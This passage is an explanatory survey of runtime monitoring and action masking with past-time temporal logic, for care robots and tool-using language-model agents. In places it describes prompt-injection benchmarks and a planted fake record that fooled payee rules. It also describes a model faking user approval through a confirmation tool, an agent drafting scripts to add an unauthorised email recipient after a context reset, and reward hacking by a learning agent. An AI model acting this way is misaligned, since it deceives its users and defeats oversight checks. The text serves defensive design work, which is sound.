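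Finally, a restart can erase the monitor state. Every bit then starts as false, and the robot is free to repeat every question that anyone has refused. As with *pending*, the remedy is a saved copy. The robot should save each refusal as soon as it records it, because with a nightly backup, an evening crash would lose the whole day's refusals.

### Monitors that can answer "unknown"

After a restart, "false" is a guess, which a monitor can avoid by using a third value, "unknown". Wang, Ayoub and colleagues developed such a monitor for past-time formulas in *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*. They had in mind a data recorder for medical devices that a safety researcher at the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder saves a snapshot of events at regular intervals and loses part of their order within each interval.

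The monitor evaluates the formula under every order of events that fits the snapshots. It reports "true" if the formula is true under all of them, "false" if it is false under all of them, and "unknown" otherwise. If one snapshot contains both a refusal and a reopening in an unknown order, the monitor reports "unknown" for whether the refusal still stands. Under the ordinary formula, which treats the snapshot as one step, the refusal would still stand.

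To test the method, Wang and colleagues evaluated 625 random formulas on 40 random traces, which gave 25,000 sequences of 21 verdicts. About 12% of all verdicts were "unknown". At least one verdict was unknown in 7,129 sequences, and in 51% of these every later verdict was unknown too. This is the same persistence as in the missed-refusal example, except that the monitor reports it. Because the formulas and traces were random, the percentages do not predict how often a household robot's monitor would return "unknown".

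The method also has two technical weaknesses. The number of possible orders grows exponentially with the number of events in a snapshot, and checking them took 97.7% of the running time. The monitor combines unknown values without accounting for how they are related, so when a refusal's status is unknown, it outputs "unknown" even for "the refusal stands or it does not stand".

The recorder in this work keeps every event but loses their order. A designer can use the same three values when events are missing from the record. Suppose the man refuses and the microphone then fails for a minute. He may have reopened the subject in that minute, so the bit becomes unknown. It stays unknown until the robot next records a refusal or a reopening. A cautious robot asks only when the bit is definitely false.

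This works only if the robot detects the gap. If it classifies a refusal as background noise, the bit stays "false". Speech recognisers can usually output a confidence score, so the designer can treat an unclear answer as "unknown" instead of as no answer.

### Inferring events that nobody observed

A monitor can sometimes work out what it missed. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, consider robots that move between offices and must not enter an occupied one. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. In their example, the monitor knows that robot 1 starts in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. Each robot moves at every step, and at the first step the cameras see only robot 1, going from a to b. The monitor then reasons as follows:

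1. At the second step, a camera sees robot 3 leaving office a. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from e to a at the first step.
2. Robot 1 was in office a when that move began, so robot 3 broke the norm.
3. From d, robot 2 could have gone only to a or e. Both were occupied, so robot 2 also broke the norm, though the monitor doesn't know which office it entered.

A full search through all combinations of unseen moves takes exponential time. Criado and Such also give a faster approximate method, which considers each robot's possible moves separately. They tested it in simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots:

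| Corridors with cameras | Violations detected from the cameras alone | With approximate reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

The method is designed never to report a violation that did not happen. This depends on strong assumptions: the monitor has a correct description of every action the robots can take, each action always has the same effect, and only the robots' actions change the situation.

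Whether an office is occupied is a fact about the present, so these figures do not show how well reconstruction works for history-dependent norms. Reconstruction could help more with those norms, because recovering one event can correct many later verdicts, but the event has to leave evidence. For example, if the half-past-seven compartment of the pill box is empty and the pills are on the man's table, the robot can infer that somebody has brought them, but it cannot recover a spoken refusal this way because speech leaves no evidence.

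Another option is to combine sensors. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a monitor by the set of histories consistent with its observations. If all of them break the norm, the monitor reports a violation. If all comply, it reports compliance, and otherwise it reports "indifference", which corresponds to "unknown". Combining two monitors leaves only the histories that neither rules out. For the rule that the robot may enter the bedroom only if invited, a door sensor detects entries and a microphone detects invitations. Neither can identify an uninvited entry alone, but together they can if their clocks agree.

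In one example, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, and three monitors that each miss some violations detect all of them when combined. Checking whether a combination of monitors is good enough for a norm is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as verifying an LTL formula.

The monitors that Bulling and colleagues build from LTL formulas never rule out what really happened, so they can represent a microphone that picks up nothing, but not one that records "yes" when someone said "no". If a sensor has ruled out the true history, combining its output with that of other sensors may leave no possible history. That result shows that a sensor is wrong, but not which one.

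*Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) gives a method for choosing sensors within a budget. In its smart-home example, a sensor on the air conditioner costs 5 units and one on the window costs 1, so the budget of 5 covers either sensor but not both. Two norms forbid changing the temperature, and a third forbids opening the window while the air conditioner is on. The window sensor alone would never reveal a violation, because even the window norm depends on the state of the air conditioner. In experiments, the method detected more violations than other fast methods and slightly fewer than an optimal search, which is too slow for large problems.

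### Changing the norm to fit the sensors

If better sensors are unavailable, the designer can replace the norm with one that the existing sensors can check. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to find the closest such norm. In its example, a norm forbids cars to exceed 60 mph on part of a road. Cars there travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph, and the camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. The closest norm that the camera can check perfectly forbids driving at 80 mph. Enforcing this norm misses drivers at 70 mph but produces no false accusations.

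The method applies to prohibitions with a starting condition, a forbidden action and an end. Alechina and colleagues write the violations of such norms with Y and S. In the refusal norm, *refuse* starts the ban, *ask* is the forbidden action and *reopen* ends the ban. To avoid false accusations, the method narrows the start and the action to cases that the monitor can identify with certainty, and widens the end to every case that might qualify. For refusals, the new norm would forbid clear repetitions of the question after a clear "no", until the man says anything that might reopen the subject. No other norm that the monitor can check and that never produces false accusations catches more violations. Finding the best such norm can take exponential time.

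That is the right direction for a monitor that hands out penalties. A robot that checks its own actions should instead treat any possible refusal as a refusal and accept only a clear reopening. A robot that follows this stricter norm also follows the original, though it will sometimes stay silent when it didn't need to.

### Missing approvals in the records of AI agents

The best evidence on how records limit past formulas comes from language-model agents, which use software tools to send emails, move money or change files. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, took recorded runs from public safety benchmarks and checked them with MonPoly. They wrote five rules of the same form, for example:

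G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a))

Under one rule, an agent may do something destructive only if somebody has already approved it. The other four rules cover switching off protections, paying money, sending data out, and operating or configuring devices.

AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in emails or web pages can hijack an agent. In its runs with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in harm. The rules flagged the last step in 347 of its 483 chains (71.8%), and DejaVu and a formally verified version of MonPoly flagged the same 347.

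The monitors evaluated the rules correctly, but the runs contained almost no approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained one, so O approved was false at every step. The rule was then equivalent to "never do anything destructive", a static rule that a list of forbidden words could enforce just as well. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

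AgentDojo could not have recorded approvals, because the user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and cannot answer a proposal. To check whether every benchmark has this problem, Kekatos and colleagues also examined τ-bench, in which agents serve airline and retail customers and must get confirmation before changing a booking or an order.

| Benchmark | Average user messages per run | Runs with an approval before the risky step |
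|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1.00 | 0% |
| STAC | 2.61 | 0.6% |
| τ-bench | 7.08 | 52.5% |

Approvals can therefore be recorded if the user has a chance to give them. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot measure how well the rules would detect them.

The past operators became useful where the record had the necessary details. One banking rule flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared in the earlier account data. It raised false alarms on 24% of harmless runs, compared with 44% for the general payment rule, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9%, and detection fell from 42.5% to 39.2%.

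These rules depend on the record, which an attacker can falsify. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an account entry, the payee rule missed 94% of the runs it had flagged before, and the email rule missed 99%. They then accepted a name as known only if it was returned by a lookup the agent itself had made. This defeated all the planted lines without changing the detection or false-alarm rates, though an attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still succeed. A home robot needs a similar safeguard, or it could mistake a voice on the radio saying "Let's go for a walk" for the man reopening the subject.

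The study also measured errors in naming events. A program sorted tools into types by keywords in their names, and it matched human labels for 47 of 54 tools. An early version searched for "ack", as in "acknowledge", so it misclassified some tools for the chat program Slack as approvals. It also misclassified some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Correcting both errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and reduced false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%.

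None of the three safety benchmarks (the third, R-Judge, has 571 records) includes real timestamps, so nobody can use them to test a rule like "only with consent from the last 24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues could only demonstrate such rules on logs they had written themselves. They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event:

- `timestamp`, `actor`, `tool` and `action`;
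- `object`, `recipient` and `source`;
- `approval_id` and `session_id`;
- `state_before`, `state_after` and `trust_domain`.

Several of these fields correspond to the household errors above. The *actor* field separates Ida's refusal from Tom's, and *object* can identify the walk whatever words the robot used. The *session_id* field shows where a restart interrupted the record, and *source* and *trust_domain* can distinguish the man's voice from the radio's. But the program that fills in a field can get it wrong. For example, if the robot mistakes Ida for Tom, it will write the wrong actor.

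The study replayed finished runs, so it doesn't show what an agent would do if the monitor blocked its tool calls. On AgentDojo, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, which would have left time to intervene.

### A language model's context as the record

A robot that runs on a language model already has a kind of record in its context, the text the model can read when it produces its next output. If that text includes the man's refusal, a separate monitor may seem unnecessary.

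There is some theoretical support for this. Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, study simplified versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. In one version, each position in the text takes information from exactly one earlier position, the most recent of those that match best. Yang and colleagues prove that these networks can keep track of exactly what past LTL formulas can express. For the refusal norm, the network can find the latest refusal or reopening and identify which of the two it was. These networks therefore also share the limits of past LTL and cannot distinguish odd-numbered visits by a nurse from even-numbered ones.

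Real models spread their attention over many positions and calculate with limited precision. Yang and colleagues cite a result that such networks, when they classify a complete text, can express only formulas built from "once" (O). These formulas cannot express the refusal norm. A trace that repeats *refuse*, a quiet step, *reopen* and another quiet step shows why. When a formula with O in front becomes true, it stays true, so any formula built only from O and the connectives eventually has the same value at every quiet step, whereas a refusal stands at only half of those steps.

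This doesn't prove that a real model will fail to track a refusal. The result concerns texts of unlimited length and networks that have no direct information about word positions, whereas most real models have it. Yang and colleagues also show that the limited-precision networks can express more when they generate text step by step than when they classify it. The positive result also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a network that tracks refusals correctly.

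A more practical problem is that the refusal may no longer be in the context. When a conversation grows too long, many agent programs replace the older part with a summary (compaction), and some clear the whole context. If the summary omits the refusal, the model is in the same position as a monitor that never recorded it.

Published accounts of such losses are few and mostly informal. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an October 17, 2026 entry from OpenAI's reports on its own agents. According to the entry, after a reset in the middle of a task, an agent switched to an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to a message, but never ran them. The entry does not establish that a forgotten instruction caused the switch.

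*What survives /compact in Claude Code* (rulestack) gives a closer example, a developer's test of Anthropic's programming agent. The main file of standing instructions was back in the context after all eight compactions, but a set of instructions the developer had loaded during the session was missing after two of them. In *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026), a user reports that Claude Opus 5.5 lost recent events from a story of more than six thousand messages after a compaction in September 2026, and filled one gap with a wrong guess. For a past formula, a wrong guess about an event is worse than a gap, because the monitor cannot mark the event as unknown.

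These cases are reason enough not to keep a refusal only in the context, though they do not show how often agents lose instructions. The language model can recognise that "Shall we get some air?" is the request the man has already refused, which the formula cannot do. A separate program can then store the bit and put it back into the context after every compaction or restart. Zava similarly recommends for permissions that the program running the agent should reload the task and its limits before the agent uses another tool. If the model misunderstood the man, the program will preserve that mistake until he next refuses or reopens the subject.

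## Using the verdict to choose actions

To prevent a breach instead of only reporting it, the robot has to consult its monitor before it acts. A simple way is to use an action mask, which removes forbidden actions from the robot's choices before it picks one.

### One formula for each action

A norm of the form G(action → condition) already contains what the mask needs. The designer collects all the norms about an action and joins their conditions with ∧, and the robot may take the action only if the result is true. For some of the robot's actions from earlier sections, the mask is:

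| Action | The robot may take it if |
|---|---|
| Propose the walk | ¬Y(¬reopen S refuse) |
| Enter the bedroom | Y(¬leave S invite) |
| Start a two-hour charge | ¬Y pending |
| Wait | true |

The norm about charging had no Y before, but it needs one in the mask because the robot chooses its action before it knows everything that will happen in the current step. The robot must then avoid making a promise and starting a charge in the same step. Suppose that at half past six a refusal of the walk and an invitation to the bedroom both stand, and the promise about the pills is pending. The mask allows only entering the bedroom and waiting, and the robot's ordinary planning software picks one of them.

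*Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The mask has a set of propositions and one pure-past formula for each action. It applies during and after training, and its propositions can differ from those that describe the learning task.

The update rule given earlier determines which actions the mask permits now from the current propositions and the truth values of all subformulas at the previous step. Varricchione and colleagues add these truth values to the state of the learning problem, much as Bacchus and colleagues did for rewards. They prove that the agent can then learn a policy that earns at least as much reward as any other policy that obeys the mask. The number of added variables grows linearly with the length of the formulas,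 but the number of possible states can grow exponentially.

### Masks and shields

Shielding, an older method, starts from a simplified model of the environment and a norm for the whole run, written with the future operators X and G. A program turns the formula into an automaton, combines it with the model and solves the result as a game between the agent and the environment. The shield then permits only actions after which the agent can still avoid breaching the norm, whatever the environment does. Building the shield takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

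Varricchione and colleagues prove that for every shield there is a mask that permits exactly the same actions, provided the mask has access to the model's state, the shield's observations and the agent's actions. Their proof constructs the mask from the shield's automaton, so it does not give a way to find the formulas with little computation. Masks need less computation because the designer has already worked out which actions lead to trouble.

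Their example of a hot-water tank illustrates this. The tank holds 100 litres and must never be full or empty, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The condition for opening the valve is:

level ≤ 93 ∧ (close → (Y close ∧ YY close))

The designer had to calculate the number 93, which does not appear in the norm. An open valve can add two litres a second, so opening it at 93 litres can bring the level to 99 before the controller is allowed to close it again. A shield would have done this calculation automatically.

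These formulas also assume that the controller can leave the valve alone. If it had to choose "open" or "close" every second, it could open the valve at 93 litres and have no permitted action a second later at 95, when the tank is too full for "open" and it is too soon for "close". The theorem about learning does not cover such cases, because it assumes that the mask always permits at least one action.

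### Two experiments with masks

Varricchione and colleagues tested masks in two simulated worlds, each a five-by-five grid. In one, a robot serves drinks and snacks to four guests at a party. It must not serve alcohol to children or give anyone a second drink or snack, but the learning program cannot distinguish adults from children or keep track of whom it has served. The mask permits a drink only if ¬O served_drink is true for that guest, and alcohol only if the guest is also an adult.

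The comparison agent had no mask and received extra reward for obeying the rules. It broke them a median of 164.5 times, whereas the masked agent could not break them. The masked agent also earned more reward and learned to complete all four deliveries sooner, probably because it had fewer actions to try.

In the other world, a boat is supposed to sail clockwise laps, but its reward has a loophole. It gains three points whenever it reaches a checkpoint in the clockwise direction and loses one point per step, so it can profit by going back and forth over a single checkpoint. An agent without a mask learned to do this and scored 0, since its clockwise and anticlockwise moves cancelled out. The masked agent learned to sail proper laps, for which the maximum score is 100. Its mask allows the boat to move west only if the last checkpoint it visited was the southern or the eastern one:

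¬(north ∨ west) S (south ∨ east)

The formulas for the other three directions are similar. As printed, all four are false until the boat has visited a checkpoint, so they need an extra clause to allow a boat that starts elsewhere on the track to move.

Both tests are small, with one agent, a short list of actions and complete information. Varricchione and colleagues planned to extend the method to several agents, continuous actions and incomplete observations. More recently, MENTOR, a system for language-model agents discussed later in this section, has applied a mask to the text a model can generate.

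### When looking back is not enough

A mask that checks only the next action can let a robot reach a state where every action is forbidden. Suppose a hospital robot must never enter the operating theatre. At a fork, the right-hand corridor is safe. The left-hand corridor leads to the theatre after two harmless steps, and the robot cannot stop or turn round in it. A mask that forbids only the step into the theatre permits the left turn, and two steps later the robot has no permitted action.

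*Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem with guards, which are functions that take the history so far and return the set of states that may come next. A guard is deadlock-free if it returns at least one state after every history it allows. A deadlock-free guard enforces a norm if it allows only runs that satisfy the norm, and enforces it perfectly if it allows all such runs.

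Every norm has a canonical guard, the formula O(start ∧ norm), where *start* is true only at step 0. This guard allows a next state if the model of the system contains a complete run that continues through that state and satisfies the norm from step 0. (The paper writes *start* as "Y false", which is false at every step under its definition of Y. ¬Y true has the intended meaning.) If the canonical guard does not enforce a norm, no guard can enforce it perfectly.

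Complete runs never end, so a practical guard looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. At the fork, it must look at least three steps ahead to forbid the left turn. Alechina and colleagues prove that with enough lookahead the canonical guard perfectly enforces any safety norm built from G and X. For a simple prohibition such as G ¬theatre, looking as many steps ahead as the model has states is enough. A path of that length that avoids the theatre must visit some state twice, so the robot could repeat the loop between those visits forever without entering the theatre.

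For a simple prohibition, the designer can also do the search in advance and list every state from which a breach is unavoidable. This takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. At run time, the guard checks one step ahead and keeps the robot out of the listed states. The method also works for history-dependent norms if the model's state includes the monitor's bits. If the robot can always stay where it is without breaking the norm, the guard does not need the list.

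These results assume that the guard can choose among all next states, but a guard cannot stop a resident from refusing a request. When a norm depends on what people do, the designer needs a game like the one used to build a shield, in which the robot and the people each control their own moves. Alechina and colleagues also assume that the guard remembers the whole past and observes it perfectly. For pure-past conditions, the monitor's bits can replace the full history, but they cannot account for events that the robot failed to record.

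### Why no guard can enforce "eventually" perfectly

Suppose a model has two states, one before the robot has brought the pills and one after. In the earlier state, the robot can wait or bring them. The robot satisfies the norm F kept whether it brings them after one step or after a million. To allow all these runs, a guard must permit waiting at every step, so it also allows the robot to wait forever. A guard that requires the pills immediately enforces the norm, but it forbids harmless delays.

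More lookahead makes this worse. With a lookahead of one step, the canonical guard requires the robot to bring the pills at once. With two, the robot could always wait now and bring them at the next step, so the guard permits waiting every time. Alechina and colleagues suggest that a designer can use the number of states as the lookahead for such a norm instead of computing the smallest sufficient value. This example has two states, and a lookahead of two is already too long.

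The deadline norm from earlier, G(due → ¬pending), avoids the problem. A guard can enforce it perfectly if the robot has enough warning to fetch the pills in time.

### A conflict that leaves no permitted action

Lookahead cannot help if two norms contradict each other. Suppose a care-home robot must ask a resident every day whether she has taken her medication, and one Monday she tells it to stop asking. The refusal norm gives the condition for asking:

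mayAsk = ¬Y(¬reopen S refuse)

Let *morning* be true at the first step of each day and *last* at the last step at which the robot can still ask. The robot may do something other than ask unless this is its last chance and it has not yet asked that day:

mayRest = last → Y(¬morning S ask)

| Step | True propositions | mayAsk | mayRest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | morning, ask | true | true |
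| 1 | refuse | true | true |
| 2 | last | false | true |
| 3 (Tuesday) | morning | false | true |
| 4 | last | **false** | **false** |

On Monday evening the robot may rest because it asked that morning. On Tuesday evening it may neither ask nor do anything else. A test covering only one day would not reveal this conflict. The robot could not have avoided the conflict by staying silent on Monday morning, because the resident can refuse before anyone asks her.

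The people responsible for her care have to decide which norm gives way. If they simply exempt the robot from asking while a refusal stands, nobody may notice that she has stopped taking her medication. Instead, they could let the robot tell a nurse:

- mayNotify = Y(¬reopen S refuse)
- mayRest = last → Y(¬morning S (ask ∨ notify))

Since mayNotify is the negation of mayAsk, the robot may always either notify or ask, so the mask is never empty. On Tuesday evening its only permitted action is to tell the nurse. If the resident can also forbid telling the nurse, the conflict returns.

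### Finding the conflict before deployment

A designer with a model of the robot's surroundings can check in advance whether a guard ever leaves the robot without a next state. According to Alechina and colleagues, this takes at most doubly exponential time for an arbitrary formula of LTL with past. Polynomial memory is enough if the formula's only temporal operator is a past one, and polynomial time is enough if it has no temporal operators. The condition for asking contains both Y and S, but the designer can store its value as a bit in the model's state, which leaves a formula without temporal operators. The check is then fast relative to the size of the model, but each stored bit can double that size.

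Without a model, the designer can use a satisfiability checker, a program that searches for any trace on which a formula is true. The reasoning tool BLACK accepts formulas with past operators. Asking it whether both medication norms can hold together would not reveal the conflict, because they do hold together on every trace where the robot asks daily and the resident never refuses. The designer should describe the impasse instead:

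F(¬mayAsk ∧ ¬mayRest ∧ ¬YO breach)

Here *breach* is true whenever the robot does something the mask forbids, so the last part limits the search to histories where the robot has obeyed so far. The designer must also add facts about the clock, for example that a new morning comes between one *last* and the next. For the original two norms, the checker can return a trace like the one in the table, which the designer can show to the care staff. If no such trace exists, the mask always leaves the robot an action.

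*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which was built for language-model agents and uses the weaker test. ContrAgent checks whether all the rules can apply and hold on the same trace, and if they cannot, it lists each minimal set of conflicting rules. The two medication norms would pass this test unless the designer had written the refusal into the assumptions of one of the rules.

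In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) built a debugger for SLEEC rules on the same principle. It looks for conflicts, redundant rules and rules so strict that they defeat the system's purpose. It shows which parts of the rules cause the problem, so that lawyers and ethicists can correct them without reading the logic.

### Testing predicted futures

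A robot can test the futures it is considering even if it cannot examine every possible one. In August 2026, Ulus proposed a logic for this called SplitLTL. Each rule pairs a condition on the past with a requirement on the future. A monitor evaluates the conditions on the recorded history to determine which requirements apply now. The robot's control software supplies predictions of what might happen next, and the monitor discards those that violate an applicable requirement. The software then chooses an action from the remaining predictions.

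For example, a rule could require the robot to be downstairs at half past seven while a promise about the pills is pending. A prediction fails if the robot charges for two hours and passes if it charges for twenty minutes. Without a pending promise, the requirement does not apply, so both predictions pass.

Past monitors can check both halves of a rule. To test a prediction, the program replaces each future operator with its past counterpart and reads the predicted states backwards, from the last to the present one. Ulus notes that an autonomous system may produce thousands of predictions, each hundreds of states long, and that the monitoring tool Reelay takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per state. At 100 nanoseconds per state, checking one formula on 1,000 predictions of 300 states would take about 30 milliseconds.

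The paper describes the design but reports no experiments with it. The method depends on accurate predictions, and the robot needs a fallback for when they all fail. As before, "eventually" also lets the robot keep delaying. If the rule is pending → F kept, the robot can choose a prediction in which it brings the pills a little later, then make new predictions at the next step and postpone the pills again.

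### Temporal rules for language-model agents

A program can check each tool call a language-model agent makes, such as a refund, before it runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Agent-C that does this. Its rules include a predicate *Before*, which looks back over the trace as YO does. For example, a shop's agent may read the details of an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. When the model generates a call, a solver adds it to the trace and checks whether the trace could still be completed without breaking a rule. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

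Agent-C has no predicate that corresponds directly to "since", so a rule with a reset event, such as a customer withdrawing consent, would need a flag. Agent-C can read this flag from the shop's database, but other software has to keep it up to date.

Three systems from 2026 mainly use future operators:

- ContrAgent adds counters and stored facts about the past to its future formulas. If it blocks a call, it tells the model why and may suggest a replacement.
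- AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, has predicates for the order of calls as well as future operators. One of them, also named *Before*, compares only the first call of each kind, so a single early approval covers every later payment.
- MENTOR, by Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, turns its rules into a game between the agent and its environment. The examples in the paper use future operators, and the position in the game records the relevant history. MENTOR blocks calls that make a breach unavoidable and suggests calls that bring the agent closer to finishing its task.

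These systems judge a run from its first step, and from there future operators can express everything that past operators can. But the designer still has to write "no refund before approval" as a future formula, which carries the translation risks described earlier. Rules with "eventually" can't be judged until the run ends. AgentLTL checks them on the finished trace, ContrAgent reminds the agent of unfulfilled duties at the end of a session, and MENTOR prevents the agent from finishing until it has fulfilled them or reached a limit on calls.

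The table gives one result for each system, without and then with enforcement. The tests differ too much for a comparison between rows.

| System | Test and model | Following the rules | Completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Retail customer service, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% of tasks | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| ContrAgent | Procedures in seven service domains, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% → 98% of forbidden requests blocked | 91% → 90% of permitted requests |
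| AgentLTL, with warnings | Twelve artificial workflows, Gemma 4 31B | score of 0.789 → 0.961 | average gain of 1.9 percentage points across seven models |
| MENTOR, with text advice | Bank procedures, Qwen3 | 37% → 80% of tasks passed in all five runs | included in the same figure |

Agent-C reaches 100% by design, because it never runs a call that breaks a formal rule. The gain was larger when the user tried to make the agent break the rules. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five without Agent-C and in none with it. Kamath and colleagues also added a tool that records the user's confirmation in the trace, so that the rules can refer to it. This fills the gap that Kekatos and colleagues found in the AgentDojo records. But if the model calls the tool without asking the user, the trace contains an approval that the user never gave, and the rule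 is still satisfied.

A guard that blocks too much reduces task success, but enforcement does not have to. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, a second language model that judged each call blocked 98% of forbidden requests, as ContrAgent did, but the agent then completed only 24% of the permitted ones. Writing the procedure into the agent's instructions blocked 94% of forbidden requests, and the agent completed 64% of the permitted ones. On a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden requests, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

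Anand and colleagues found that agents under other guards often kept repeating a blocked call because they got no guidance on what to do instead. MENTOR's advice helped the stronger models most. Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to follow it. In one set of tests, Llama 3.1 did better with a mask on the text itself, which gives zero probability to any word fragment that can only lead to a forbidden tool. MENTOR relies on a language model, Claude Opus 5 in these tests, to translate the written procedure into formulas, and its checks do not guarantee that the formulas are correct.

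The response to a blocked call can matter as much as the rule. Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses across seven models. In the first, AgentLTL blocked the call with a warning but let it through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. This raised compliance for five models and slightly lowered it for two that had already scored highly. In the second, AgentLTL ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, which gave three models their lowest scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.596 without enforcement, 0.867 with warnings and 0.530 when violations could end the run. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping an agent halfway through a transaction can do harm, so a designer has to decide for each rule whether the agent should try something else, undo what it has done or call a person.
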